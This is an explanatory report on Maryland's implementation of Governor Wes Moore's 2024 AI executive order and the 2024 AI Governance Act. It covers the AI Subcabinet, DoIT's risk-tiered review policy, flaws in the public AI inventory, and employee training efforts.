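# How Maryland carried out Governor Wes Moore's 2024 executive order on artificial intelligence

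## The order, the officials in charge and their reports

On 8 January 2024, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland signed an executive order on how the state's agencies should use artificial intelligence (AI). An executive order needs no vote of the legislature, and a later governor can withdraw it. Moore's order named six principles for the state's use of AI and set up a group of senior officials, the AI Subcabinet, to put them into practice. It also called for an action plan, staff training, several studies and help for agencies that wanted to try AI tools. Later that year the state legislature, the General Assembly, turned much of the order into law.

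The Maryland Department of Information Technology (DoIT) does most of the work required by the order and writes most of the progress reports. Nearly all the figures and judgments about the order's results therefore come from the people carrying it out.

### What the order requires

The six principles are fairness and equity; innovation; privacy; safety, security and resiliency; validity and reliability; and transparency, accountability and explainability. Most of them are cautions. Agencies should watch for bias, protect privacy from the design stage, check that a system keeps working as intended, and be able to explain its outputs to residents and oversight bodies. The innovation principle instead commits the state to looking for ways AI could improve services.

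Parts C to G hand out the work:

- Part C creates the AI Subcabinet, chaired by the Secretary of Information Technology.
- Part D tells the subcabinet to write and carry out an action plan that turns the principles into practice.
- Part E covers people: training for state workers, particularly in generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content), and ways for outside experts to serve the state on short projects.
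- Part F asks for studies of what AI means for Maryland's workforce, economy and security.
- Part G supports pilots. DoIT has to look at whether the state has the infrastructure to test AI safely, and the Department of General Services, which runs much of the state's purchasing, has to create a model for buying and running small trials.

The order sets no deadlines or penalties, so its enforcement depends entirely on the governor's authority over his own appointees. UMBC's *Maryland governor signs executive order guiding AI use*, a news item on the university's AI site, noted at the time that the order also did not specify how the government intended to use AI. Anyone checking whether Maryland did what it promised has to use the deadlines in the law that followed.

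### What the 2024 law added

The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024* (2024), or Senate Bill 818, took effect in July 2024. It put the subcabinet into statute, so a future governor cannot abolish it alone. The duties it gives the subcabinet closely follow those in the order, including the action plan, training, short-term outside talent and support for trials. The act also requires the subcabinet to oversee the state's inventory of AI systems, the monitoring of high-risk AI, and agencies' compliance with state policy. High-risk AI is, roughly, AI that can significantly affect people's safety, rights, privacy or access to essential services.

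The act also has a calendar:

- By 1 December 2024, DoIT had to adopt policies on high-risk AI, and the subcabinet had to send the governor and the legislature a roadmap for studying AI in state services.
- By 1 June 2025, several bodies outside DoIT's direct reach had to have compatible policies of their own.
- From 1 July 2025, no agency may buy or deploy a new AI system that does not comply with DoIT's policies.

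Deadlines for inventories and impact assessments (written reviews of a system's likely harms and safeguards) run from December 2025 into 2027. The act's rules for agencies contain no fines. The closest they come to a penalty is the ban on non-compliant systems, which works only if the policies exist.

The Maryland Department of Information Technology (DoIT)'s *Responsible AI Policy* (2025) took effect on 23 May 2025, almost six months after the December deadline. It was still in time for the July bar on new systems, but the bodies that had to match DoIT's policies by 1 June had only nine days to do so.

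Those bodies include the offices of the Attorney General, the Comptroller and the State Treasurer, which the act exempts from its main rules. The exemption is probably because none of the three officials answers to the governor, as voters elect the first two and the legislature chooses the treasurer. Each office must still write its own policies for high-risk AI that are "functionally compatible" with DoIT's. For public universities and Baltimore City Community College, the act exempts only AI systems used solely for research or teaching. They too must write compatible policies for those systems and, from September 2025, report yearly to DoIT on any that count as high-risk. The act applies only to the executive branch, so it does not cover the legislature's own offices, the courts or local governments.

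### The people who run it

Katie Savage chairs the AI Subcabinet as Secretary of Information Technology. Its other members under the act are the secretaries of Budget and Management, General Services, Labor, and Commerce, the director of the Governor's Office of Homeland Security, the state's chief privacy, data and information security officers, and the governor's Senior Advisor for Responsible AI. Any of them can send a deputy. The governor may add other members of his cabinet, and by late 2025 the Department of Education also had a seat.

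The senior advisor leads the work day to day, and the post is about five months older than the order. Moore announced it in August 2023 along with other technology appointments, including the state's first chief technology officer, according to Conduit Street's *State Announces Five New Tech Hires, Including First-Ever AI Advisor* (2023). The job went to Nishant Shah, who had led product work on responsible AI at Meta.

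The subcabinet took longer to start work. In December 2025 Savage wrote to the governor and the legislature's leaders that Shah had "operationalized" it after the act gave it legal existence on 1 July 2024. Her letter, the Maryland Department of Information Technology's *Sufficiency of the Governor's Artificial Intelligence Subcabinet and Evaluation of Potential Transition* (2025), dates the subcabinet from about then, not from the January order. If that is right, the subcabinet, which was central to the order, did little as a group in its first six months.

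Shah also built a staff, the AI Enablement team at DoIT, which drafts AI policy, reviews agencies' requests and helps build pilots. In *Lt. Governor Miller Hosts State and Academia AI Summit*, the governor's office calls it the state's first such team. In January 2025 it had three people, for an executive branch with dozens of agencies. By February 2026 it had at least a product director and a senior program manager, and DoIT had won philanthropic funding to hire an engineering director for two years as a fellow of the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit group.

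The act requires the governor to give the subcabinet "sufficient resources" but lets him decide the amount. He may, but need not, include up to $3 million a year in the budget for partnerships and contracts. Neither Savage's letter nor the slides that DoIT showed the Senate two months later gave a budget or headcount for the AI work.

Shah left in January 2026, and the post had no permanent holder for about four months. His successor, Michael Boyce, started in late May, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Moore Names Boyce to Lead Responsible AI Efforts* (2026). Boyce began his federal career as a refugee officer. He later founded and led the AI Corps at the US Department of Homeland Security, a team of 50 experts who worked across the department and for other federal agencies. He also helped write federal policy on generative AI at the White House budget office. He came to Maryland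 from U.S. Digital Response, a non-profit that gives governments free technical help, according to StateScoop's *Maryland names former federal AI leader as state's responsible AI senior advisor* (2026).

*Governor Moore Announces Senior AI Advisor for State of Maryland*, a June 2026 press release from the Office of Governor Wes Moore, lists four parts of Boyce's job: arranging public-private partnerships, coordinating product strategy, updating the governing documents and coordinating the subcabinet. Savage, who was still secretary, said that Boyce would take the state "from 1 to 10 in responsible AI adoption". The release dates the Responsible AI Policy to 2024, and StateScoop repeated that date, but the policy's first page is dated 23 May 2025. The incorrect date hides the fact that the policy missed its deadline.

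### The January 2025 roadmap

The first major product of this work was the roadmap that the act required by 1 December 2024. It came out in January 2025, about a month late, and its text is in the State of Maryland's *Maryland's AI Strategy*. Half of the roadmap is a strategy for 2025, the closest match to the action plan in part D of the order. The other half is a set of plans for the studies that the act required.

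The strategy starts from a modest picture. At the beginning of 2025, its drafters wrote, the state's use of AI was "relatively minimal", and the ordinary checks on new software had been enough to manage the risk. They expected that to change as requests grew. For the year ahead they set five aims:

- Build a more formal system for governing AI, and fit it into the checks that agencies already go through when they acquire software.
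- Improve the state's data, since an AI tool that works from unreliable records gives unreliable answers.
- Move from opportunistic trials to planned ones, with playbooks for turning a successful trial into a working service.
- Raise what the drafters called the state's "AI IQ" through courses, internships and a network of practitioners.
- Study AI in the critical areas named in the act.

The aims are sensible but hard to fail. Not one comes with a number. The drafters wanted a higher percentage of state workers to take AI courses, for example, without recording what the percentage was or what it should become. They were franker about the weak point of government pilots, and hoped to avoid "the fate of dozens of PoCs taking resources but not yielding benefits". (A PoC, or proof of concept, is a small trial to see whether a tool works before an agency buys it or puts it into regular use.)

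The studies are more concrete. They cover 12 domains, if the studies of state employees and of the wider workforce count as one, and in each the roadmap names the offices in charge. Most also have dates. These are the 11 apart from the workforce:

| Domain | Offices in charge | What they planned for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Governor's Office of Homeland Security | Guidelines and a resource library by March |
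| Local schools | Department of Education | Teaching guidelines in the autumn, recommendations by December |
| Health care and human services | Departments of Health and Human Services | Sector guidelines by June, findings by December |
| Cybersecurity | DoIT's security office | Risk framework, priority uses and pilots by December |
| Job and business creation | Department of Commerce | Economic impact report and recommendations by December |
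| Data privacy | DoIT | Acceptable-use rules by June, risk register by October, recommendations by December |
| Criminal justice | The courts' information systems office | Work "throughout 2025" |
| Public safety | State Police and Governor's Office of Homeland Security | Work "throughout 2025" |
| Licensed occupations | Departments of Labor and Health | Survey out by June, recommendations by December |
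| Elections | State Board of Elections | Analysis of data from its misinformation-reporting portal by December |
| Procurement | Department of General Services and DoIT | Work throughout the year |

Criminal justice, public safety and procurement have no separate delivery dates. A mistaken AI output could harm an individual most in the first two. The public safety plan acknowledges this risk, citing algorithmic bias and civil liberties, and describes a "deliberate, measured, and transparent" approach. The criminal justice plan is less thorough. It proposes a subcommittee of judges and officials, some interviews, and experiments with chatbots and with automating clerks' work, although the act had asked whether AI should be used in criminal justice at all.

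The overall promise was to share the results with the governor and the General Assembly by December 2025. Those results could be a report, a list of recommendations, a pilot, an agency workstream or a change of policy, depending on the findings and on "resourcing". That range is so broad that an outsider would struggle to show that a study had not happened.

### Is the subcabinet enough?

The act also required the subcabinet to report on whether it was sufficient for the state's AI goals or whether Maryland should turn it into a department or an independent unit. In her two-page letter of 2 December 2025, Savage reported that the subcabinet found its current structure "sufficient and effective", and she advised against a separate body "at this time".

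She argues that because DoIT chairs the subcabinet and runs its operations, the subcabinet can draw on the people who already handle the state's security, privacy and technology purchasing. A new department would need its own specialists or would have to borrow DoIT's. Her argument is reasonable, and it may well be right for a team that had begun the year with three people.

The evidence for "effective" is much weaker. Savage wrote that the subcabinet had proved itself as a forum for setting agendas, making decisions and building strategy, but she did not say how often it had met or name a decision it had made. She gave no measure of agencies' compliance, no cost for the alternatives and no comparison with other states. Her letter does not mention the late policy, the late roadmap or the 12 studies, which were due that same month. Savage also chairs the subcabinet she was judging, although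 the legislature set up the evaluation that way.

She did concede that the subcabinet could do better. For 2026 she planned to make more use of workgroups, bring in more outside experts, and treat the subcabinet as one of several ways to spread AI through the government. Her case also relied on having a Senior Advisor for Responsible AI close at hand in DoIT, but that post was vacant within weeks.

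### What became of the studies

On 12 February 2026 two members of DoIT's AI staff and an adviser from the Department of Labor briefed the Senate's Education, Energy, and the Environment Committee. Their slides, *Briefing on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Bell, Maffeo and Mo, 2026), cover the roadmap's aims one by one. On governance, the presenters reported three finished products: a statewide policy, a process for reviewing agencies' proposals and a first public inventory.

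The slides contained much less about the studies. According to one slide shown to the senators, agencies in the subcabinet had "crafted" reports and recommendations, and the results would feed into the 2026 strategy, with "more soon". Its only example was the workforce study, and the slides neither linked to nor summarised a finished report. The Labor slides point to at least one delay. They list surveys on licensed occupations under "ongoing efforts", but under the roadmap the surveys were due to go out by June 2025 and the analysis was due by September.

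In August 2026 the state's strategy page still showed the plans for the studies but no results. In September WBFF's *Wes Moore says Marylanders have reason 'to be concerned' about AI* (2026), a Baltimore television station's report, mentioned the December 2025 target for the workforce recommendations but cited no published outcome. Agencies may have sent findings privately to the governor or legislators, and some of the work may have gone straight into policy, as the roadmap allowed. Either way, residents had little way to learn what the state had found about AI in the courts or in elections.

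In a written statement for the same hearing, Donna Edwards of the Maryland State and DC AFL-CIO, a federation of labour unions, argued that agencies should talk to unions before they adopt AI, and that workers should be able to negotiate over how it affects their jobs. The roadmap had promised meetings with labour leaders, but neither it nor the order provides for bargaining.

### The legislature's own workgroup

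The General Assembly also created a workgroup on AI implementation, separate from the subcabinet, through a 2025 law, House Bill 956. The workgroup was to study AI in Maryland and make recommendations. Its subjects include the government's own use of AI, so it could have given legislators advice that did not come from DoIT.

Maryland's AI Implementation Workgroup did not meet between July 2025 and June 2026. The University of Maryland Center for Cyber, Health, and Hazard Strategies' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Implementation Workgroup Annual Report* (2026) explains that the President of the Senate and the Speaker of the House must jointly appoint the workgroup's chairs and had not done so. Without chairs, the workgroup could not legally convene, consult anyone or adopt a recommendation. All six Senate seats and four House seats were also vacant. The centre, which staffs the workgroup, used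 the year to draft bylaws, sort the subject into policy areas and build a database of AI bills from every state. The legislature was responsible for this failure, not Moore's administration, but it left the Department of Information Technology's (DoIT) account of its own work without the check that lawmakers had designed.

### The September 2026 principles

On 22 September 2026 Moore announced new AI principles on protecting residents from new threats, giving workers and their unions a voice, and keeping children safe (Office of Governor Wes Moore, *Governor Moore Outlines AI Framework to Protect Marylanders*, 2026). The principles mainly concern AI outside state government, and *Moore proposes AI rules to protect Marylanders, wading into national debate* (Wood, 2026) covered them as proposed rules for AI in Maryland. The line most relevant to agencies in *Protecting Marylanders in the Age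 of Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Governor Wes Moore, 2026) is the goal of keeping "human judgment at the center of consequential decisions". The introduction states this goal without attaching a new duty or a date.

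## How agencies' AI uses are reviewed and listed

State agencies already had rules on human judgment before the September 2026 principles. Since May 2024, DoIT has barred staff from using off-the-shelf generative AI for sensitive decisions about individuals. A year later it issued a full policy with four levels of risk, and by February 2026 it had published a list of agencies' AI tools. The review process is fairly thorough as written, but the list is much weaker and omits most of the risk information the legislature wanted.

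### From interim guidelines to a policy

The Maryland Department of Information Technology's first rules, *Interim Guidance for the Responsible Use of Commercial Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), took effect on 9 May 2024. Moore approved the AI Governance Act the same day, according to the Maryland General Assembly's record of the bill. The guidance, a seven-page memo from Savage to all executive branch staff, covered free and paid commercial tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, but not software that the state had customised.

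The memo barred staff from entering any information about individuals, even in anonymised form, and let them upload only documents that were already public. They could not use the tools to make sensitive decisions about benefits, hiring, investigations or enforcement. They had to check the output against another source and open accounts with their work email. The state had no agreements with the main vendors at that point, so employees who accepted a tool's terms were responsible for complying with them.

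A table adapted from Vermont's guidelines set out how much of a text AI could write. For a press release, AI could contribute up to a quarter of a first draft if the agency cited it. AI could write up to about half of a public web page and more than three quarters of an email, as long as a person edited the result. Staff could not use content written entirely by AI for any purpose in the table. These shares are hard to measure, and usually only the writer would know them, so the table probably worked better as a reminder than as an enforceable rule.

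In the memo, Savage promised a fuller policy and a formal approval process later in 2024. The State of Maryland's strategy lists a first version of the intake process among that year's work. The policy did not take effect until 23 May 2025, and it did not fully replace the interim guidelines. DoIT's *The State of Maryland's Responsible AI Policy Implementation Guidance* (2025), issued the same month, still refers staff to the interim guidelines for advice on commercial tools.

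### Who does what

DoIT's *The State of Maryland's Responsible AI Policy* (2025) divides the work between three groups:

- DoIT runs the intake process, advises on high-risk AI and on whether to buy or build a tool, and publishes the AI inventory each year. It also writes "governance cards", short guides to using AI for particular tasks.
- The AI Subcabinet oversees the strategy, coordinates decisions that affect the whole state and advises the governor. The policy gives it no routine part in individual requests.
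- Each agency appoints an AI lead, who makes sure that the agency's projects follow the rules from first idea to regular use. The agency has to submit its proposed uses, carry out impact assessments, monitor high-risk systems and retire those that fail.

Agencies therefore do much of the work, though some had expected DoIT to do it. When the Maryland Department of Legislative Services estimated the cost of an earlier version of the bill in its *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024), multiple agencies told its analysts that they lacked the expertise to conduct their own inventories and impact assessments and would rely on DoIT. The analysts put DoIT's extra costs at about $1.7 million in the first year, including $1.5 million for outside consultants. They warned that DoIT might need more consultants if many more systems than expected required assessments.

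The concern was reasonable because DoIT's AI team was small. An AI lead can coordinate an assessment, but naming one does not give an agency the specialist skills needed to test a system for bias.

### A request, step by step

DoIT's *Request Software or Technology* describes the intake process as it stood in June 2026. An agency first emails DoIT to explain why its request involves AI, attaches the relevant documents and confirms that it has read the policy, the guidance and the governance cards. DoIT then passes the request to its AI team and sends the agency a form.

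The agency then describes the problem it wants to solve, the benefits it expects, how it will measure success and what other tools or studies it has considered. It also proposes a risk level. DoIT suggests that staff draft all this with Gemini, using a ready-made prompt that also asks for examples of limited-risk and high-risk uses. That could save time, but staff who accept Gemini's answer too readily would be relying on it for part of the judgment that the form is meant to record.

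DoIT reviews the proposed level against its risk matrix. An agency that is unsure should ask DoIT or choose the higher level.

| Risk level | What it covers | Usual data | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Extreme risks that no safeguard can offset, such as unlawful mass surveillance | Any | A ban |
| High | Significant effects on people or on critical government operations | Levels 3 and 4, sometimes lower | Impact assessment before use, steps to reduce risk, human oversight of critical decisions, monitoring |
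| Limited | Moderate or low impact, with people making the important decisions | Mostly level 2, some level 1 | Disclosure and basic tests of fairness and accuracy |
| Minimal | Negligible risk, such as a spam filter | Mostly level 1, some level 2 | Standard technology and security reviews |

The data levels come from a separate state policy that classifies information by sensitivity. Level 1 is public. Level 2 is for internal use, such as draft budgets and memos. Level 3 is confidential information that the law protects, including health, financial and student records. Level 4 is restricted information whose disclosure could cause severe harm, such as criminal justice records and federal tax data.

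For a high-risk proposal, the agency must also complete DoIT's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and a separate privacy assessment. DoIT and the agency then work out how to reduce the risks. DoIT may ask for a proof of concept first, or for particular privacy measures.

Limited-risk projects can often go straight to development or purchase. A high-risk project may get only conditional approval, for example to run a proof of concept or to go live with continuous monitoring. DoIT's instructions set no time limit for a review and give no count of requests approved, changed or refused. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the process stops bad projects or how long it delays good ones.

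Once a system is running, the agency should track its accuracy and errors, check samples of its decisions for bias, give users a way to report problems, and be ready to switch the system off. The guidance also calls for a new impact assessment of each high-risk system at least once a year. If staff learn that an AI system has caused harm, DoIT's original policy memo requires them to tell their supervisor, their agency's AI lead and DoIT.

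Two exceptions weaken these rules. The first covers software that DoIT has already approved. The policy directs agencies to take "any new or modified AI system use case" through intake, but the instructions let staff use AI features that a vendor adds later without a new request. Agencies that handle personal information can book an optional meeting with the AI Enablement team. The exception is practical because vendors add such features constantly, but it means that a harmless product could gain a much riskier function without a new review.

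The second exception concerns systems that become unacceptable after launch. The policy bans unacceptable uses "entirely", but its procedure for retiring systems lets an agency head grant an exception after a review and inform the subcabinet. An agency can also keep a service running under a repair plan if stopping it suddenly would cause significant disruption. People affected must be told and allowed to opt out.

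### Three examples

DoIT's sample request is for a chatbot that answers the public's questions on an agency's website. The agency expects it to shorten waiting times and free staff for harder cases. It aims for at least 90% correct answers, more than 80% user satisfaction and 30% fewer calls and emails within six months. The chatbot uses public information and some internal material, so the proposed risk level is limited. DoIT reasons that a wrong answer might confuse someone but would not do irreparable harm.

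That label fits only if the agency keeps the chatbot to general information, such as opening hours or forms. The sample chatbot would also help with "accessing records" and answer questions about eligibility. If it retrieved a resident's own confidential records, it would be handling level 3 data, which would make it high risk under the policy. Even without such data, a wrong answer about eligibility could lead someone not to apply for help.

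DoIT's second example is a tool that decides who qualifies for services such as Medicaid or housing assistance. It is high risk because it uses confidential personal and financial data, and because a mistake could leave someone without health care or a home. An agency would need a full impact assessment before using it, along with tests for bias, stronger security and human oversight. The policy does not ban automated eligibility decisions outright, so human oversight is an essential protection.

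The third example is a system that uses only public data to predict crime hotspots and allocate police. DoIT treats it as high risk because past bias in policing could shape the predictions and send too many officers to certain communities. More patrols could then produce more recorded offences there, which would seem to confirm the original prediction. Judged on data sensitivity alone, the system would look limited-risk or minimal-risk.

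Using only public data does not guarantee an AI system a low rating. Data sensitivity measures the harm that a leak could cause, but a system can also harm people through the way an agency uses the information.

Sensitive data can raise a rating by itself. The policy states that systems "will be considered high-risk" if they use level 3 or 4 data, while the implementation guidance treats those levels as a likely sign of high risk. A tool that only corrects the grammar in a confidential health record would therefore need a full impact assessment under the policy, but an agency could argue under the guidance that it does not. DoIT should settle which reading applies, or agencies with similar tools may follow different rules.

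### What the law requires agencies to list

The AI Governance Act required every agency it covers to make an inventory of its high-risk AI systems by 1 December 2025, update it regularly and give it to DoIT. DoIT must publish a combined statewide list. Counsel Stack's *Maryland § 3.5-803* (2026) shows the same requirement and deadline in the 2026 code.

FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-803* (2025) sets out seven details that an agency must record for each system. DoIT's public inventory is spread over two main pages. *Maryland AI Use Cases* lists what each agency does with its tools, and *Systems and Software in Use* describes the tools themselves. Between them, the May 2026 version of the first page and the September 2026 version of the second cover four of the seven details:

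| Detail required by law | In the public inventory? |
|---|---|
| Name of the system | Yes |
| Vendor, if there is one | Yes, though a few entries have "TBD" |
| What the system can do | Yes |
| Its purpose and intended uses | Yes, with many errors |
| Whether it had an impact assessment before deployment | No |
| Whether it makes high-risk decisions itself or supports them | No |
| Summary of the latest impact assessment | No |

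Residents would need the missing details to judge whether a system is safe. Omitting them may be legal, because the law requires agencies to record all seven details but requires DoIT to publish only "an aggregated statewide inventory", without specifying its contents. DoIT must also withhold details that are likely to compromise a system's security. That requirement might justify some gaps, but it is unlikely to explain why no entry has a risk level.

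The inventory goes further than the law in one respect. DoIT's overview page, *AI Inventory*, describes a list of all AI uses, including routine ones such as automated note-taking. This gives a fuller picture of how agencies work, but it makes any high-risk systems hard to find because they appear unmarked among dozens of writing assistants.

### What the inventory contains

On 1 May 2026, the list of AI uses had 132 entries covering 51 agencies and offices. It had 52 headings because the Department of Emergency Management appeared twice under slightly different names. The State Highway Administration had 16 entries and DoIT had 13, while many smaller offices had only one.

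Of the 132 entries, 69 describe something that an agency or employee "intends" to do. The policy requires agencies to add uses only "once in production or use", so either these entries do not belong on the list or their descriptions are out of date. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much AI the state uses.

A few entries in the inventory are not AI uses. One DoIT entry is a plan to count employees who use public ChatGPT accounts, and a Department of the Environment entry is a plan to audit who is using ChatGPT. A Department of Health entry records that a user wants to turn off Gmail's AI features, partly because the user finds them annoying. These entries read like help desk requests, and DoIT may have copied them into the inventory without checking whether they described an AI use.

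Some titles in the list don't match the tools they describe. At the Board of Public Works, the entry for Grammarly, a writing assistant, is titled "Video Editing Assistant". Zoom's tool for transcribing public meetings is listed as "Predictive Healthcare Analytics", and a tool that analyses data at a veterans' home is listed as "Marketing Content Generator". The last 22 entries are all titled "AI Productivity Tool", including those for tools that search legal filings or look for fraud.

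The most likely cause is a spreadsheet error that moved the titles out of line with the other columns. Many of the wrong titles would fit a different entry. For example, "Leetron Vision" is a traffic-camera system at the State Highway Administration, but the name appears as the title of a rewriting tool at the State Library Agency. The mistake should be easy to fix, but it was still there in May, about three months after DoIT had told senators about the inventory, which suggests that nobody was checking the list closely.

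Another 23 entries use the same sentence to describe Gemini as a tool for "general productivity enhancement", including drafting, summaries and research. The Public Defender, who represents people accused of crimes, has the same description as a county health department. The description may be accurate, but it doesn't specify which documents staff put into Gemini or whether those documents contain confidential information.

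Several systems on the list could be high risk under DoIT's own policy:

- The Office of the Public Defender uses JusticeText to examine video and audio evidence.
- The Office of the State Prosecutor uses ScanWriter to find unusual transactions in fraud investigations.
- The Department of Human Services plans to use FirstTouchAI to report on caseworkers' contact with clients.
- The Commission on Civil Rights plans to use AI to help process complaints.
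- The Department of Veterans and Military Families plans to use Hospice Dynamix at a veterans' home. The software connects to health records and predicts how long patients will stay.

The systems page also lists a planned tool that would classify and analyse documents from people applying for benefits, but the May list of uses has no matching entry. The inventory gives no risk level for any of these systems, so readers cannot tell which ones DoIT considers high risk. None of this shows that an agency has broken a rule, since each system may have been carefully reviewed.

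### Impact assessments and their deadlines

According to FindLaw's January 2025 text of the code, agencies have until 31 December 2026 to complete impact assessments of high-risk systems that they procured on or after 1 February 2026, and until 1 July 2027 for older systems. An earlier version of the bill, which the Department of Legislative Services analysed, would have made the first assessments due by the end of 2025 and those of older systems by February 2027.

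Neither deadline had passed by early December 2026, so a missing assessment does not breach either one. DoIT's policy is stricter and requires an assessment before any high-risk system goes into use. If agencies have followed it, assessments should already exist for high-risk systems launched since May 2025.

The legal definition of high-risk AI is less settled than it appears in DoIT's policy. The Maryland General Assembly's text of the act leaves the details of both that definition and impact assessments to regulations that DoIT must adopt. DoIT's policy and guidance give their own definitions and cite no such regulations. If agencies disagree with DoIT about whether a system is high risk, a formal regulation would be a firmer basis for a decision than a memo.

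The act and the guidance also differ on who should help people harmed by a high-risk system. Under the act, DoIT's policies must require DoIT to notify them and explain how they can opt out. The guidance makes the agency responsible for guiding them, with DoIT's help "as needed", so the agency that caused the harm could be in charge of explaining it.

DoIT's policy, intake and inventory pages contain no completed impact assessments or monitoring results. Agencies may have unpublished ones, since under the guidance they are to publish summaries only "if appropriate". The pages also contain none of the ongoing legal analysis called for in part D of the governor's order, although under the policy DoIT consults legal teams on the intake process.

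The law requires agencies to complete the assessments by the December deadline but does not require them to publish the assessments in full. Agencies must include a summary of each result in the inventory they send to DoIT, and DoIT could publish those summaries by adding a column to its existing list.

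## Training state employees and recruiting AI talent

The review process depends on employees who can describe an AI tool accurately and recognise its risks. Part E of the governor's order addresses that need through training and short-term outside experts. Maryland has since offered its employees a good range of free courses and found some outside help, but DoIT's main accounts of the work do not include the number of employees who took a course.

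### Free courses from InnovateUS

On 24 September, eight months after Moore signed the order, the Maryland Department of Information Technology (2024) announced free AI courses and workshops for state employees. InnovateUS, which teaches digital, data and AI skills to government workers, provides the training. Its founder, Beth Simone Noveck, was New Jersey's first chief AI strategist. More than 100 contributors from government, business and education helped shape the training, according to Government Technology's *Maryland to Offer Free AI Training to State Employees*. New Jersey and California were also working with InnovateUS, so Maryland could join an existing programme instead of writing its own material.

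Employees take the courses online at their own pace, and InnovateUS also holds several workshops a week on AI topics for civil servants. The Maryland Department of Information Technology's *Initiatives* page also lists courses on human-centred design, or planning a service around the people who will use it.

InnovateUS describes its courses as "no-cost", and DoIT's announcement mentions no contract price. The courses therefore probably require more staff time than money from the state, and some offices have little time to spare. In a survey for *State of Respect*, a report by the state employee union AFSCME Maryland, 81% of respondents said they had experienced short staffing and 75% said their workload had grown in the past two years. Managers in short-staffed offices may find it hard to release people for an optional course.

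### Courses in Workday

The state offers five more courses through Workday, its human resources software. The State of Maryland's *AI Training* page describes them as follows:

- **Designing AI Projects in Government:** types of AI, choosing projects and improving data.
- **Implementing AI Projects in Government:** expanding a project, finding skilled staff and handling the ethics of generative AI.
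- **Understanding Risks and Building Resilience:** putting AI into use responsibly.
- **Using Generative AI in Government:** using the tools in daily work while managing the risks.
- **Introduction to Data Privacy:** why personal information needs protection and how to manage it.

The last two courses are the most useful for an ordinary office worker. Since May 2024, DoIT's rules have required staff to check what commercial AI tools produce and to keep information about individuals out of them. The state presents both courses as optional, but the rules also apply to employees who have never taken them.

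The Workday courses are open to all state staff except contingent workers, usually meaning contractors and temporary workers. This is a significant gap, because contractors do a lot of the state's technology work. According to AFSCME Maryland, the state spent $247 million on information services consulting in the 2023 fiscal year. Some of those consultants may know more about AI than the employees they work with, but they will not necessarily know Maryland's rules on data and risk.

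Agencies can also ask DoIT for online or in-person training on a subject of their choice. Courses for particular jobs are still "in the pipeline". Nishant Shah, then the Senior Advisor for Responsible AI, raised the idea of linking AI training to jobs in procurement and human resources, according to Route Fifty's *Maryland partners with tech companies to build an AI-ready workforce*. Procurement would be a sensible place to start, because a purchasing officer who can question a vendor's claims about accuracy or data use could stop the state from buying a poor system.

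### The Attorney General's requirement

From 2026, all employees of the Office of the Attorney General, including those who are not lawyers, must complete at least one hour of AI instruction as part of their continuing education, according to InnovateUS. The office is using a series of courses for government lawyers that covers everyday generative AI tools and the design of AI policy. Staff learn how to supervise an AI tool's work, identify risks and protect confidential information.

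The governor's order does not cover the office of Attorney General Anthony Brown, who is an elected official. He set the requirement himself, so it should not count as a result of the order.

The one-hour requirement is short, but it sets a minimum for everyone. Voluntary courses tend to attract people who are already interested, and an employee who sees no harm in pasting a confidential file into a chatbot may never sign up. Brown probably found a requirement easier to introduce than Moore would, since he could add the hour to one office's existing education policy. InnovateUS's launch announcement included no completion figures.

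### How many employees took a course?

The roadmap aimed to have a higher share of employees take AI courses but gave no figures. When DoIT staff briefed the Senate in February 2026, the slides by Bell and colleagues included the number of interns and the number of people who had used one of the state's chatbots, but nothing on training enrolment. Savage's December 2025 letter and the current training page don't give enrolment figures either.

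DoIT could probably produce some of these figures easily, because employees enroll in the Workday courses through their own accounts. A count by agency would show whether the training had spread across the government or had mostly reached a few enthusiastic offices. Completion rates would show whether people finished the courses they started.

Neither figure would measure what employees had learned, since they can click through an online course without taking much in. A short test before and after the course would be better evidence, as would a follow-up months later on how employees were using AI. The privacy course includes a survey, but it is optional and meant to improve the course.

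DoIT could also evaluate the training by comparing how often trained and untrained staff propose the wrong risk level during intake. This would test their ability to judge risk, the skill the state most needs its employees to have.

### Interns, fellows and the Community of Practice

To bring in outside talent, the roadmap aimed to make it easy for students and researchers at Maryland's universities and colleges to join agency projects. The clearest result is the state's first AI internship programme, which placed 17 interns at a range of agencies. Without writing any code, one intern built a chatbot to sort public comments, and the host agency planned to use it if it passed quality tests. That is the only intern project on the Senate slides, so it is hard to tell how useful the other placements were.

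The Federation of American Scientists, the non-profit behind DoIT's two-year engineering director, also worked with DoIT and the Department of Labor on short-term fellowships. The fellows advise on AI literacy, and their placements are close to what part E of the order describes. The philanthropic funding for the engineering director is a good deal for the state, but when it ends, Maryland will have to pay the salary itself or lose the expertise.

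Technology companies have also provided some help. Under a partnership announced in November 2025, Anthropic gives staff in certain departments access to its Claude models, and experts from Percepta help them turn ideas into working services. Shah told Route Fifty that the arrangement would help raise the state's "AI IQ". The Office of Governor Wes Moore's *Governor Moore Launches New AI Innovation Lab* includes a similar promise to "upskill everyone in the process" of building new tools. People often learn well on real projects, but a company that sells AI has an interest in how much of it the state uses, so employees also need training from people without that interest.

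Members of the AI Community of Practice, which began in 2024, show each other how they use AI in their jobs. The state invites people from any level of government in Maryland to join. Staff can also book office hours to ask about the AI policy, the intake process or how to turn on generative AI at their agency. In December 2025 the Maryland Department of Information Technology listed the community as one of the ways it spreads AI, but it gave no figures for membership or attendance.

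### The Data Academy

The roadmap also promised a Maryland Data Academy, where employees would learn how data affects AI systems. The academy now seems to exist in some form, because the Maryland Department of Information Technology's *Maryland Data Literacy Program* page describes it in the present tense as having courses, certifications, events and its own website. The page does not give an opening date or the number of participants.

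Other state documents suggest that progress was slow. The Maryland Chief Data Office's *Data Literacy*, an older page, says the state is developing three courses, on data management, data stewardship and data for executives, and expects to release them "shortly". The Maryland Council on Open Data's *Annual Report* (2026) still describes data training for state employees as a future plan and does not mention the academy. The omission is odd because DoIT's own data office prepared the report. However, the report is mostly about public datasets, and the academy may have been running by then.

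### The study of state government jobs

Ideally, the state would work out which of its jobs AI is likely to change before choosing training courses. The roadmap gave that analysis to the Department of Labor and the Department of Budget and Management. They planned to find out which public-sector jobs would need new AI skills, review existing training programmes and identify areas where the state should limit or avoid AI. They also planned to consider how the state might use AI in hiring.

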